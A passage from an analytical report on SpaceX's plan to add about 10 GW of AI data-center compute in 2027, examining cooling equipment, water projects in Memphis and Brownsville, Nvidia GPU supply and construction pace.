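The earlier estimate of about 15 GW of plant therefore fits Vera Rubin in a hot climate fairly well. If the chips needed chillers for all their heat, SpaceX would need almost 3 GW more. If the chillers used 0.5 watts per watt of heat, the top of the blog's range, the total would be over 20 GW, although the best modern chillers use less.

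Annual savings can be misleading because a site without a grid connection needs enough generators for the hottest hour, even if its chillers run for only 1 percent of the year and use little energy. Gas turbines also lose perhaps a tenth of their output or more in such heat. NVIDIA estimates that liquid cooling saves a 50 MW data center over $4 million a year in cooling energy and water. That would be about $80 million for a gigawatt, less than 1 percent of the $10 billion a year its chips could earn, so needing fewer generators is worth much more to SpaceX than the lower bills.

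This will affect SpaceX first in Memphis, where most of its existing chips predate Rubin. The power sources counted earlier total about 2.6 GW, including the new TVA link, and can run 2.1 GW of chips with 15 percent overhead. If chillers raise the overhead to 35 percent on a July afternoon, the same sources can run only about 1.8 GW.

### What SpaceX has installed

xAI rented cooling equipment for Colossus I to save time. Musk said in February 2025 that the company had leased about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. The site was about 300 MW when complete, so by that measure the national rental fleet could cool at most about 1.2 GW. Renting may help a new site open early, but it cannot supply much of the cooling for a 10 GW program.

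xAI bought its own chillers for Colossus II. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by 22 August 2025, with about 200 MW of cooling capacity in total, which they estimated was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. xAI had acquired the building only on 7 March, so it installed about five chillers a week on average.

The campus has since gained a building called MiniHard. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up. SpaceX would need 270 to 300 chillers for that building if it used the same size, about 1.7 MW each, but it is unclear whether it did.

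In November, between 5,000 and 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol, an antifreeze, spilled from a SpaceXAI facility in Southaven and reached a drainage ditch, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* (Haslam, 2026). State officials said there was no risk to residents' health. The spill is evidence that the site uses a closed loop for at least some of its cooling, since glycol would escape from an open tower. It was small for a system of this kind, because a loop cooling a gigawatt circulates about 6,000 gallons every second.

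### Water for Memphis

xAI promised residents of Memphis a plant that would clean municipal wastewater for use in cooling, so that its data center would not drain the local supply. The plant would cost $80 million and recycle up to 13 million gallons a day, with any surplus going to other businesses, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *SpaceXAI to Resume Work on Memphis Data Center Wastewater Facility*. By the arithmetic above, that is enough for 1.4 GW of chips cooled entirely by evaporation, or 1.8 GW at NVIDIA's rate.

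Work on the water reuse project began in the autumn of 2025 and stopped in April 2026. E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* reported that nobody would say why, and that the company's chief executive had praised the project a month earlier. Wastewater Digest later attributed the pause to resources being shifted to the expansion of Colossus II. That explanation is plausible, because construction crews and engineers are harder to replace than $80 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity.

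SpaceXAI has promised to resume work on its wastewater recycling plant but has not yet done so. Memphis mayor Paul Young said the company's president, Michael Nicolls, had committed to resuming work "no later than Q1 2027", according to ConstructConnect's *SpaceXAI Sets Q1 2027 Restart for $80M Wastewater Recycling Plant*. The company repeated the promise on X in August, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI once again said it will restart work on water plant*. Even if work resumes on time, the plant may not be finished by the end of 2027.

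Hardiman warns in *XAI water recycling plant on indefinite pause* that, until the plant is finished, xAI and TVA could keep taking billions of gallons from the aquifer that supplies the region's drinking water. TVA runs a nearby gas power plant that also needs cooling water. The delay matters a good deal to Memphis but probably very little to the 2027 target, because the air-cooled chillers at Colossus II use almost no water and SpaceX can keep using the existing supply at Colossus I.

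### Water for south Texas

As part of a land deal with SpaceX, Brownsville, Texas, agreed in August to remove about 445 acres near its port from the city limits, and SpaceX agreed to contribute up to $220 million for public water projects, according to Garcia (2026) in *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land*. The company had told city commissioners that it would withdraw the offer unless they approved it that day. KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026) reports that the data center will be on this land, where the city's moratorium on data centers does not apply.

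The money will pay to reclaim 8 million gallons of wastewater a day and to expand a desalination plant by about 10 million gallons a day. The Rio Grande Valley Business Journal's *SpaceX, Brownsville and the $220 Million Water Deal* describes the reclamation project as indirect potable reuse, meaning treated wastewater goes back into a natural source before the city draws it out again for drinking. The desalination plant treats brackish groundwater, which costs much less to treat than seawater because it contains less salt.

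Brownsville uses about 21 million gallons of water a day, so another 18 million would nearly double its supply. Evaporative cooling for a large data center could use all of that additional water. SpaceX plans about 4.3 GW of fuel cells at the site, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas*. With normal reserves, those could run about 2.8 GW of chips. Cooling towers for those chips would use about 20 million gallons a day at NVIDIA's rate, or 27 million if evaporation removed all the heat.

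The city also plans to use the water itself. Mayor John Cowen Jr. told Garcia that the projects would let Brownsville reduce or end its reliance on the Rio Grande, which now provides 70 percent of its supply. SpaceX will pay $40 million upfront and the rest in six quarterly installments, which would run to about the start of 2028. The new water is therefore unlikely to arrive in time for chips installed in 2027, so SpaceX will almost certainly have to cool most of them with air and use water only on the hottest days.

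### Buying enough coolers

If SpaceX cooled 10 GW of chips with the same chillers as at Colossus II, it would need almost 6,000 of them, or 114 a week throughout 2027. That is more than 20 times the rate at which it installed the first 119. It would need fewer chillers with Vera Rubin. If dry coolers did most of the cooling and the chillers were sized for 30 percent of the heat, 10 GW would take about 1,800 chillers, or 34 a week. It would also take about 10,000 dry coolers of 1 MW each and 5,000 CDUs of 2 MW each.

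Dry coolers should be the easiest to get in bulk. They are mainly coils, fans and steel frames, so many factories can make them. Chillers also need large compressors, which come from fewer suppliers. A buyer in 2025 typically waited six months to a year for a large chiller, and the wait may be longer now. Manufacturers generally report orders in dollars rather than gigawatts, so it is hard to tell how much of their 2027 output is still for sale. At 2025 delivery times, SpaceX would have to order most of the chillers it needs for 2027 by the spring.

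SpaceX has decided to build only on Nvidia hardware from now on. Bavto points out that this narrows the range of racks and coolant distribution units it has to design for. SpaceX can order thousands of identical units and train crews on a single layout. Bavto also notes that the decision concentrates all the risk of delay in one supply chain. Supermicro already sells a standard 5 MW block for Vera Rubin with 1,152 GPUs and all the cooling equipment, from the cold plates to 1 MW towers outside. Ten gigawatts would require about 2,000 such blocks.

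SpaceX is also redesigning the rack. In August, Musk described the new version as a "radical simplification" of the NVL72 and said SpaceX would use it on the ground and in satellites. A simpler rack could have fewer hoses and joints to leak, although Musk gave no details about its cooling. Rocket companies are familiar with liquid cooling, since large rocket engines pump fuel through narrow channels to keep their walls from melting. Constellation Research's *SpaceX's Q2 takeaways* quotes Musk as saying SpaceX was applying a small part of its rocket and satellite expertise to data centers.

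SpaceX does not appear to have announced a chiller, dry cooler or coolant distribution unit of its own. Its best-known plan to make equipment in-house is the turbine-blade foundry, which *Musk tackles key AI power bottleneck with in-house turbine foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) describes as an attempt to relieve a shortage of power equipment. That choice suggests SpaceX expects more trouble getting turbines than cooling equipment.

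### Why electricity is the tighter limit

The evidence points mainly to power as the constraint on AI, though Musk usually mentions power and cooling together. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in early November that Musk had more than 8 GW of power under management, against more than 9 GW of data center capacity coming online. They wrote that the sites go up so fast that the power supply is often identified during construction. Their data center figure doesn't list cooling separately, but a data hall isn't finished without it. If the 8 GW refers to generating capacity, it would support only about 5.3 GW of chips under the middle assumptions, and the gap would be much wider than it looks.

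A shortage of cooling is also less of a constraint than a shortage of power. A GPU that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which reduces its power use and its heat. In the example of the 38°C afternoon, a Vera Rubin site with no chillers could keep its water cool enough by cutting the chips' power by 30 percent. If it had to do that for 200 hours a year, it would lose less than 1 percent of its computing, worth about $70 million per gigawatt at Cleanview's figure. A builder whose chillers were late could therefore open the site and add them before the next summer, whereas a site with neither turbines nor a grid connection could not open.

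This works only for chips that accept warm water. Without enough chillers, a hall full of GB300 racks would have to run slower for much of the year or leave some racks switched off.

A sudden cooling failure is more dangerous than a shortage. If the outdoor coolers stop while the pumps keep running, the water for a gigawatt of chips warms by 10 degrees every two minutes, assuming the two-minute circuit described earlier. If the pumps stop, the chips have to shut down within seconds. The batteries therefore need to back up the pumps as reliably as they back up the chips.

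A cooling shortage could show up as lower revenue per gigawatt in the summer quarter, tenant complaints about slow or missing machines, or rented chillers arriving in hot weather. SpaceX's nameplate figures would not show a shortage of either cooling or power. These signs would not always distinguish a cooling shortage from a power shortage, since turbines also produce less on hot afternoons. A site that was also short of power in mild weather would have a problem other than heat.

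The first big test of warm-water cooling could come next summer. Musk said in October that SpaceX planned to finish a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin processors by the end of June, according to 金融界. At 227 kW for every 72 processors, the cluster would give off about 1.4 GW of heat as the hottest months begin. That is seven times what the first 119 chillers at Colossus II could remove.

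## Getting enough Nvidia chips

SpaceX expects to install about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs a month through 2027. If all of them are from the new Vera Rubin generation, that pace adds about 7.6 GW in a year. Adding 10 GW in a year would take about 264,000 a month, and SpaceX would have to buy between a third and a half of everything Nvidia is likely to sell to data centers. Nvidia can probably make that many GPUs, but it is less clear whether the company will sell so large a share to one customer.

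### The delivery plan

In the October call, according to 金融界's translation, Musk said SpaceX would add about 200,000 GB300s a month for the rest of 2026 and keep up that pace in 2027, when most of the new GPUs would be Vera Rubins. At that rate, the training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubins planned for the end of June would use a little over two months of deliveries.

Musk had given a more detailed schedule on X on 24 September, according to *马斯克放下豪言* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. He said Colossus II had 110,000 GB200s (the model before the GB300) and 440,000 GB300s. Another 220,000 GB300s would come online the following week, 220,000 more in November and, with luck, a final 220,000 at the end of December, bringing the site to 1.21 million GPUs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 230,000 older GPUs at Colossus I, which would bring the total for both sites to the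 1.44 million that Morales reported as the goal for the end of 2026.

All the additions are multiples of 110,000 GPUs, mainly because of the number of fiber-optic cables that a central switch can take, according to Musk. GPUs that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so each block needs its own network. SpaceX's compute should therefore come online in steps of about 0.2 GW for a block of GB300s and 0.35 GW for a block of Vera Rubins.

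Ten gigawatts of Vera Rubins would be 29 such blocks, or one every 13 days. The autumn schedule had six blocks in about three months, or one every 15 or 16 days, so SpaceX would have to install blocks only about a fifth faster than it planned to in late 2026. Much of the increase in gigawatts comes from GPUs that each draw more power, which makes it easier to buy and install enough chips to reach the target but doesn't make it easier to find the electricity.

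### From GPUs to gigawatts

SpaceX has not published the total power draw it assumes for each type of GPU. For a GB300, a reasonable range is 1.4 to 2.0 kW. The low end is roughly the rated power of the GPU alone, and the high end adds its share of the CPUs, switches and fans in the rack. At 200,000 a month, GB300s would add 0.28 to 0.40 GW a month, or 3.4 to 4.8 GW a year, which is less than half the target.

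Vera Rubin GPUs draw much more. Supermicro's figure of 227 kW for a rack of 72 works out to 3.15 kW each, which is near the maximum because the figure is for sizing the cooling. Nvidia reportedly also offers a lower power setting of about 190 kW a rack, or 2.6 kW per GPU. The total should also include network switches and storage outside the rack, which might add 10 percent.

| GPU and assumed draw | GPUs for 10 GW | Needed per month | Added in a year at 200,000 a month |
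|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, 1.4 kW | 7.1 million | 595,000 | 3.4 GW |
| GB300, 2.0 kW | 5.0 million | 417,000 | 4.8 GW |
| Vera Rubin, 2.6 kW (lower power setting) | 3.8 million | 316,000 | 6.3 GW |
| Vera Rubin, 3.15 kW (227 kW rack) | 3.2 million | 264,000 | 7.6 GW |
| Vera Rubin, 3.5 kW (with equipment outside the rack) | 2.9 million | 240,000 | 8.3 GW |

At 200,000 GPUs a month, none of these rows reaches 10 GW. Each GPU would have to draw 4.2 kW, too much for the standard rack. Musk's two October statements, about the pace of installation and about 10 GW, are therefore consistent only if deliveries rise during 2027. At 3.15 kW per GPU, deliveries would have to rise by about a third. If they didn't rise, SpaceX would end 2027 with 10 to 10.6 GW in total, about what Musk promised in August but well short of 13 GW.

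The number of chips SpaceX needs each month also depends on when it switches from GB300s to Vera Rubins. If it installed only GB300s in the first quarter, at 200,000 a month and 1.7 kW each, it would add about 1 GW by the end of March and would then need 316,000 Vera Rubins a month for the rest of the year.

Nameplate compute is the number of GPUs multiplied by an assumed power draw per GPU, so the figure SpaceX reports also depends on that assumption. If the company assumed a 10 percent higher draw for each Vera Rubin, the same chips would count as 11 GW instead of 10 GW.

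### What counts as one GPU

"GPU" can mean either a whole chip package or one of the pieces of silicon, called dies, inside it. GB300 and Vera Rubin packages each contain two large dies that work as a single processor. Nvidia used to count dies when it described its future products, so in 2025 it called the Vera Rubin rack the NVL144. It later went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack the NVL72. A forecast that uses the older name can appear to include twice as many GPUs.

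SpaceX almost certainly counts GPUs by package rather than by die. Its 1.44 million GPUs are supposed to amount to 2.5 to 3 GW at the end of 2026, or 1.7 to 2.1 kW each, which is about right for a mix of older packages and GB300s. If it were counting dies, each package would draw 3.5 to 4.2 kW, about twice what a GB300 rack can supply per package.

The best-known public estimate comes from The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. It dates from August, when the target was a total of close to 10 GW, and assumes that the whole expansion uses Vera Rubin. Growing from 1.4 GW to 10 GW adds 8.6 GW, which would take about 2.7 million packages at 3.15 kW each, so "over two million" is correct but low. The October target would take about 3.2 million packages, which contain 6.3 million dies.

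### The supply chain behind each GPU

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the dies on silicon wafers. In a step called advanced packaging, it then mounts two dies on a larger base beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is ordinary computer memory stacked in layers so that it can feed data to the GPU fast enough. Electronics manufacturers build the packages into trays and the trays into racks, and the customer links the racks with optical fiber.

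The table gives rough quantities for 10 GW of Vera Rubins. The wafer figure assumes 50 usable dies per wafer, and the packaging figure assumes 12 to 16 packages per wafer.

| Part | Needed for 10 GW | Main makers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 6.3 million, from about 127,000 wafers | TSMC | under a tenth of TSMC's output on this generation of technology |
| Advanced packaging | 17,000 to 22,000 wafers a month | TSMC | 13 to 19 percent of capacity forecast for the end of 2026 |
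| High-bandwidth memory | 25 million stacks, or 0.9 billion gigabytes | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about a quarter of the world output forecast for 2026 |
| Racks | 44,000 | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | 120 a day |
| Optical transceivers | about 13 million | many suppliers | four per GPU, with two layers of switches |

The last column uses forecasts made in 2025. TSMC was expected to have packaging capacity of about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 115,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, and the world's HBM output for 2026 was expected to be about 3.75 billion gigabytes. Capacity should grow again in 2027, although estimates for that year vary widely. Nvidia has usually taken more than half of the packaging capacity, so SpaceX's needs would fit within Nvidia's share.

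Memory supply looks tighter. In August Musk called memory the current limiting factor for AI and said output was growing by about 20 percent a year and demand by 200 percent, according to SpaceX. If both figures held for a year, supply would meet only 40 percent of demand at the old price. Makers can shift production from ordinary memory to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area, so the shift would leave less memory for phones and personal computers. New memory factories take two years or more to build, so those that will supply 2027 already exist or are nearly finished. Besides HBM, a Vera Rubin rack needs 54 terabytes of slower memory for its CPUs, more than twice the amount attached to its GPUs.

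TSMC and the memory makers all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. SemiAnalysis lists the output of these machines among the obstacles to very fast growth in data centers. This constraint matters more for 2028 than for 2027, because a machine delivered next summer would need months of installation and testing before it added many chips.

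Nvidia has tried to secure its supply by ordering far ahead. *SpaceX’s $2 Trillion Pitch* (Beren, 2026) puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $119 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026. By August its memory commitments alone had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts total supply commitments at $390 billion in November.

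Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so the revenue of about $740 billion that it forecasts for the next fiscal year would cost about $185 billion to produce. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts are twice that, although some probably run past 2027 and higher memory prices inflate the total. Even so, ordering too few parts seems unlikely to leave Nvidia far short of its forecast. A late factory or a defect in one component is a bigger danger.

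Long production times reduce the time SpaceX has to catch up. An advanced wafer spends three or four months in the factory, and packaging, testing and rack assembly take perhaps two or three more. TSMC would have to start most of the wafers for the June training cluster by about the new year. If TSMC has not started a GPU's wafer by June, that GPU is unlikely to be running in a SpaceX data center by the end of December.

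Shortages of smaller parts can also delay a site. A GPU without its optical transceivers cannot connect to the others in its block, although SpaceX could still count it as installed. Manufacturers would also have to set up and test production of a new design, SpaceX's own simplified rack, while increasing output.

### How far Vera Rubin had got by November

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and management called the rollout the fastest in the company's history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That removes one of the larger risks in the August plan, which relied on a product that customers did not yet have. Nvidia's previous generational change, to racks of 72 GPUs, went badly at first because of leaks and overheating.

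The volume was still small compared with SpaceX's plans. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. We can convert this into GPUs by assuming that Nvidia's equipment costs $25 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.7 million to $7.9 million per rack. The upper end is the earlier allowance for chips, racks and networking, and the lower end assumes that part of that money goes to other suppliers.

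At those prices, $20 billion buys 180,000 to 250,000 GPUs. That was Nvidia's supply for all customers worldwide that quarter, although it was shipping for only part of the quarter. SpaceX would need about 790,000 GPUs in an average quarter of 2027, three to four times as many. The June cluster alone would take about twice that first quarter's output.

Nvidia has raised output this quickly before, and it expects total revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter. But getting enough chips looks harder in the first half of 2027 than in the second, because supply of the new chips will still be growing, every large customer will want them, and SpaceX needs 440,000 for a single cluster.

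### SpaceX's share of Nvidia's output

Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year runs from about February 2027 to January 2028, so it nearly coincides with SpaceX's buildout. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent that year, up from an earlier forecast of 70 percent. If the final quarter of the current fiscal year matches the forecast, revenue for the year should be about $424 billion, which implies about $741 billion for fiscal 2028. Data centers brought in 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. If that share holds, data center revenue will be about $690 billion in fiscal 2028.

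| Compute SpaceX adds in 2027 | Spending on Nvidia equipment | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | $125 billion to $175 billion | 18 to 25% |
| 7.6 GW (200,000 Vera Rubins a month) | $190 billion to $266 billion | 28 to 39% |
| 10 GW | $250 billion to $350 billion | 36 to 51% |

Cape Fear Advisors estimated the share at 29 to 58 percent of Nvidia's revenue run rate, a similar range measured against a different base.

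If SpaceX bought about $50 billion of equipment from Nvidia in the current fiscal year, other data center customers bought about $340 billion. Selling SpaceX enough equipment for 10 GW next year would leave $340 billion to $440 billion for those customers. Their combined purchases could then grow by at most 28 percent, and might not grow at all, even as Nvidia's total grows by 75 percent.

Other companies also plan to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced in 2025 that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and that Anthropic would start with 1 GW. Both companies can spread their deployments over several years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 10 GW of data center capacity in the contracts Microsoft signed in the first seven months of 2026. Most of that capacity arrives in late 2027 and 2028, so Microsoft will want chips when SpaceX's orders peak.

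Anthropic and Google compete with SpaceX for Nvidia's GPUs but also rent computing from it, so a GPU that Nvidia sends to Memphis may end up doing Anthropic's work. Large AI companies can also buy other chips. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's plans include 6 GW of AMD hardware and about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic's include up to 5 GW of Amazon capacity and 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs. If they shift more work to those chips, Nvidia will have more GPUs to sell to SpaceX.

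Nvidia also has its own reason to favor SpaceX. If Musk is right that the industry will lack 15 GW of power for its chips in 2027, many customers will have to store GPUs or postpone orders, and Nvidia would rather sell to a customer that can switch them on. But this applies only while SpaceX has enough power, and its existing sites were already short of power in September.

### What the understanding with Nvidia is worth

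Musk's only evidence for the supply is a sentence from August saying that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia that it would receive "a very significant percent of their GPUs next year". SpaceX did not give the percentage or say whether a contract guaranteed it. A fifth of Nvidia's output would surely count as very significant, but it would be enough for only 4 to 5.5 GW, according to the table above.

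SpaceX seriously considered Google's TPUs and AMD's chips before deciding to use only Nvidia's, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who think Nvidia probably won the business by offering to help with the financing. Exclusivity gives Nvidia a reason to put SpaceX near the front of the queue, because a customer that doesn't buy rivals' chips helps keep those rivals small.

SpaceX has publicly ruled out chip suppliers other than Nvidia, so it has no second source. If Vera Rubin ran late, OpenAI could move some work to AMD, but SpaceX would have to redesign its racks and software first, and by then AMD would probably have sold most of its 2027 output. Ruling out other suppliers publicly also means SpaceX can hardly threaten to leave if Nvidia delivers less than SpaceX hoped.

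Bavto describes GPU allocation, more than the skill of rocket engineers, as the real competitive advantage in Musk's account. Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, similarly calls the stock of Nvidia chips one of the main attractions of SpaceX's data center business. If both are right, the plan's most important asset is its chip supply, which outsiders can't inspect.

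*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and that finance chief Colette Kress took over as interim chief. Kress told analysts that it was "business as usual" and raised the growth forecast. Unlike a signed order, an informal understanding might not survive a change of chief executive, particularly if a permanent successor worried about depending on one customer for 40 percent of sales, or about angering the cloud companies that had bought most of Nvidia's chips until then.

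### Why Terafab comes too late

SpaceX and Tesla are planning their own chip factory, Terafab. According to Beren, it would be the largest chip plant of its kind, built at Tesla's Gigafactory Texas with several stages of production in one place. Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026) includes Terafab in an account of how the company could reach 10 GW. Terafab could matter a good deal to SpaceX later, but it cannot supply chips for 2027.

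TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, with decades of experience and a manufacturing process it already knew. Terafab is planned to reach volume production in 2028, which would be faster than TSMC even though the process is new to Terafab's owners. Chipmaking machines have long waiting lists, and a new factory usually scraps many of its first wafers while engineers track down defects.

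Terafab's first working wafers would not contain Vera Rubin GPUs either, because Nvidia designed that GPU for TSMC's process. Moving it to another factory would mean redoing much of the physical design, which often takes more than a year. SpaceX could make its own chip instead, but it has said it will build only on Nvidia. Johnsen gave no cost or schedule for Terafab when asked in August about the capital needed for such projects. The site may contribute to the 2027 target only as a place to put a data center.

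### Whether chips or power run out first

In August, Musk said the limiting factor was memory, and therefore chips. In October, he said it was power, cooling and infrastructure more than the chips themselves. Both statements can be true if the first was about what the whole industry can make and the second about what SpaceX can switch on, but Musk did not draw that distinction.

Bavto points out that the earlier case for building spare power plants holds only while GPUs remain the largest cost and their allocation remains the constraint. If SpaceX did get 20 GW of power and cooling running, it would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity.

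At 200,000 Vera Rubins a month, SpaceX adds 7.6 GW of chips. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, these need about 11.4 GW of power plant capacity, or 57 percent of the 20 GW it plans. A power shortage would limit the use of those chips only if more than 43 percent of the new capacity were late. At 264,000 a month, a delay to a quarter of the power projects would leave slightly too little power for the chips.

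On Musk's figures, chips are the tighter limit, because the stated pace of installation falls short of 10 GW and the stated power plan exceeds what the chips need. But the chip plan is more solid than the power plan. Nvidia is shipping the product, has ordered the parts and has raised its forecast, partly because suppliers have promised more support. The roughly 8 GW of power that Knuhtsen and colleagues found in November would run only about 5.3 GW of chips if that figure refers to generating capacity, which is less than SpaceX would add at 200,000 GPUs a month. Musk's October claim therefore seems right for now, but it would no longer hold if SpaceX came close to its power goal.

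GPUs are also easier to move than turbines. Nvidia can send a rack to whichever site is ready, while a turbine needs a gas line and a permit at a particular site. In October, a builder can still hope to make up a shortage of chips by taking over an order from a competitor whose building is behind schedule, but it is probably too late to make up a shortage of power before the year ends.

A chip shortage would leave SpaceX with finished halls that have electricity and cooling but few racks, the opposite of what a power shortage would cause. SpaceX's quarterly reports should give an earlier warning. At 200,000 GPUs a month, Vera Rubins add about 1.9 GW of nameplate compute per quarter, while GB300s add 0.8 to 1.2 GW. If SpaceX is still adding only about 1 GW in the second quarter of 2027, either the Vera Rubins are arriving late or SpaceX is getting fewer of them than Musk expected.

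## Sites, buildings and construction speed

To install 10 GW of chips in 2027, SpaceX has to finish about 0.83 GW of data center space every month. MiniHard, a new building in Memphis, can hold 450 to 500 MW and took five to eight months to build, depending on what counts as finished. SpaceX would need about 21 buildings of that size in a year. It had 3.6 GW under construction in early November 2026, which is nearly enough to keep up that pace if buildings take five months but well short if they take eight. It also needs more sites, because none of its announced campuses outside the Memphis area has both permission and power for more than about half a gigawatt of chips.

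### What a site needs

Land alone is rarely the problem. SpaceX's planned campus in Cochise County, Arizona, would fit a 6 GW load on 747 acres, or about 125 acres per gigawatt. At that density, 10 GW of chips, plus their cooling, would need about 1,500 acres (about 2.3 square miles), not counting power plants.

Land that has everything else a data center needs is much harder to find. A site has to be near a large gas pipeline or a strong transmission line. It needs long-distance fiber-optic cable, preferably along two separate routes so that one cut cable doesn't disconnect every customer. It needs some water, though not much if dry coolers provide most of the cooling. Thousands of construction workers have to live within commuting distance or find lodging nearby, and local officials have to approve the plans quickly. A site that lacks any of these may not open until 2028.

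Refitting an old factory or warehouse removes some of the work, because the walls, roof, roads and drains already exist and the land usually has industrial zoning. Crews can start on wiring and pipes at once and keep working when it rains. But few empty buildings are large enough, have floors that can carry racks weighing well over a ton, and stand near a gas pipeline. A new building takes longer to enclose, but its owner can choose the location and lay out the halls for liquid cooling from the start.

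### The building record

SpaceX's reputation for building quickly comes from a few projects around Memphis. The table lists their usually reported build times. The sizes of Gun Range and Spam are estimates, explained below.

| Building | Start | Finish | Power for chips | Condition at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus I, refit | about May 2024 | September 2024, after 122 days | about 300 MW, but only about half at first | first 100,000 GPUs installed |
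| Colossus II, refit | March 2025 | August 2025, after six months | about 200 MW | chillers in place, chips not yet running |
| MiniHard, new | walls from March 2026 | August 2026, after about five months | 450 to 500 MW | building finished |
| Gun Range, new | about August 2026 | planned for the end of November | about 440 MW | "operational" |
| Spam | unclear | planned for December | about 440 MW | "operational" |

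xAI says it took 122 days to build Colossus I with its first 100,000 GPUs, which draw roughly 150 MW, and another 92 days to double the number of GPUs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the usual figure of 300 MW in 122 days. The pace in xAI's account is about half that in megawatts, though still remarkable for 2024.

The six-month figure for Colossus II covers the time until xAI had enough chillers for 200 MW. *Colossus 2*, the research group Epoch AI's timeline based on satellite images and company filings, shows that some gas turbines were still not connected on 8 September 2025. The first 110,000 chips came online around 19 October, about seven and a half months after xAI acquired the building.

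MiniHard was SpaceX's first large data center on bare ground. The five months in the table are a forecast that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues made in August. MiniHard is apparently the "Building 3" in Epoch AI's timeline, which had only half a roof in mid-June. In August Epoch AI predicted that SpaceX would finish the building in February 2027, because it still needed three sets of dry coolers, but Epoch AI counted it as operational by 28 October. That was between seven and eight months after the walls began to rise, so the five-month figure probably covers the building but not the computing inside it.

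The difference matters because customers pay for chips that run. Over seven and a half months, MiniHard added about 63 MW a month, more than twice as much as the first stage of Colossus II, so starting on bare ground doesn't seem to have slowed SpaceX down. But MiniHard was part of an existing campus, with crews, managers and a power plant nearby, which a new site in Texas or Arizona would not have at the start.

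SpaceX is fast by industry standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites.

### Gun Range and Spam

Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction at Gun Range, a recently purchased plot just south of the Tennessee line, to take about four months. The plot is almost certainly the 51-acre former police training ground opposite the Southaven power plant. Strebig reported that the city gave SpaceX's affiliate that land in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities.

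Around the start of November, Musk wrote that Gun Range was "tracking to be operational by end of November" and Spam in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). The city had approved the design of the Tulane Road building, presumably Gun Range, only on 1 September, 90 days before the end of November. A four-month build ending in November would have started a month before the approval.

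As of 5 December, SpaceX does not appear to have announced that Gun Range was running. That is weak evidence of a delay, since Musk often posts about such milestones and posted about the TVA connection on 29 November. Spam was not due until the end of the month. It is named after a meat plant that it will eventually replace, and it isn't clear whether SpaceX is converting the plant or building beside it. Harress asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator to confirm the plans, and none provided answers.

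The two buildings probably hold 220,000 GB300s each. Musk's September chip schedule had blocks of that size due at the end of November and the end of December, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), and those dates match the buildings' dates. SpaceX's stock-market filing, as quoted by Epoch AI, gives 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s, or 2 kW each. At that rate, each building would hold about 440 MW of chips, close to the size of MiniHard.

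This also helps explain Musk's year-end forecast of about 3 GW, "perhaps 2.5". SpaceX had 1.7 GW at the end of September, and the block of chips due around the start of October would bring it to about 2.1 GW. Gun Range would raise the total to 2.6 GW, and Spam would raise it to 3.0 GW. If both slipped into January, SpaceX would end 2026 with about 2.1 GW, unless it found room for the chips in other halls.

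### How much has to be under construction

The amount of construction in progress depends on how long each building takes:

capacity under construction = capacity finished per month × months per building

To complete 0.83 GW a month when each building takes five months, SpaceX needs about 4.2 GW under construction at all times. It had 3.6 GW under construction in early November, or 86 percent of that. The table shows how much this requirement changes with the build time.

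| Time per building | Needed under construction for 10 GW a year | Finished in a year with 3.6 GW always under way | Latest start to finish by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as planned for Gun Range | 3.3 GW | 10.8 GW | end of August 2027 |
| 5 months, as reported for MiniHard | 4.2 GW | 8.6 GW | end of July 2027 |
| 7.5 months, until MiniHard was running | 6.3 GW | 5.8 GW | mid-May 2027 |
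| 24 months, the upper limit for other large sites | 20 GW | 1.8 GW | end of 2025 |

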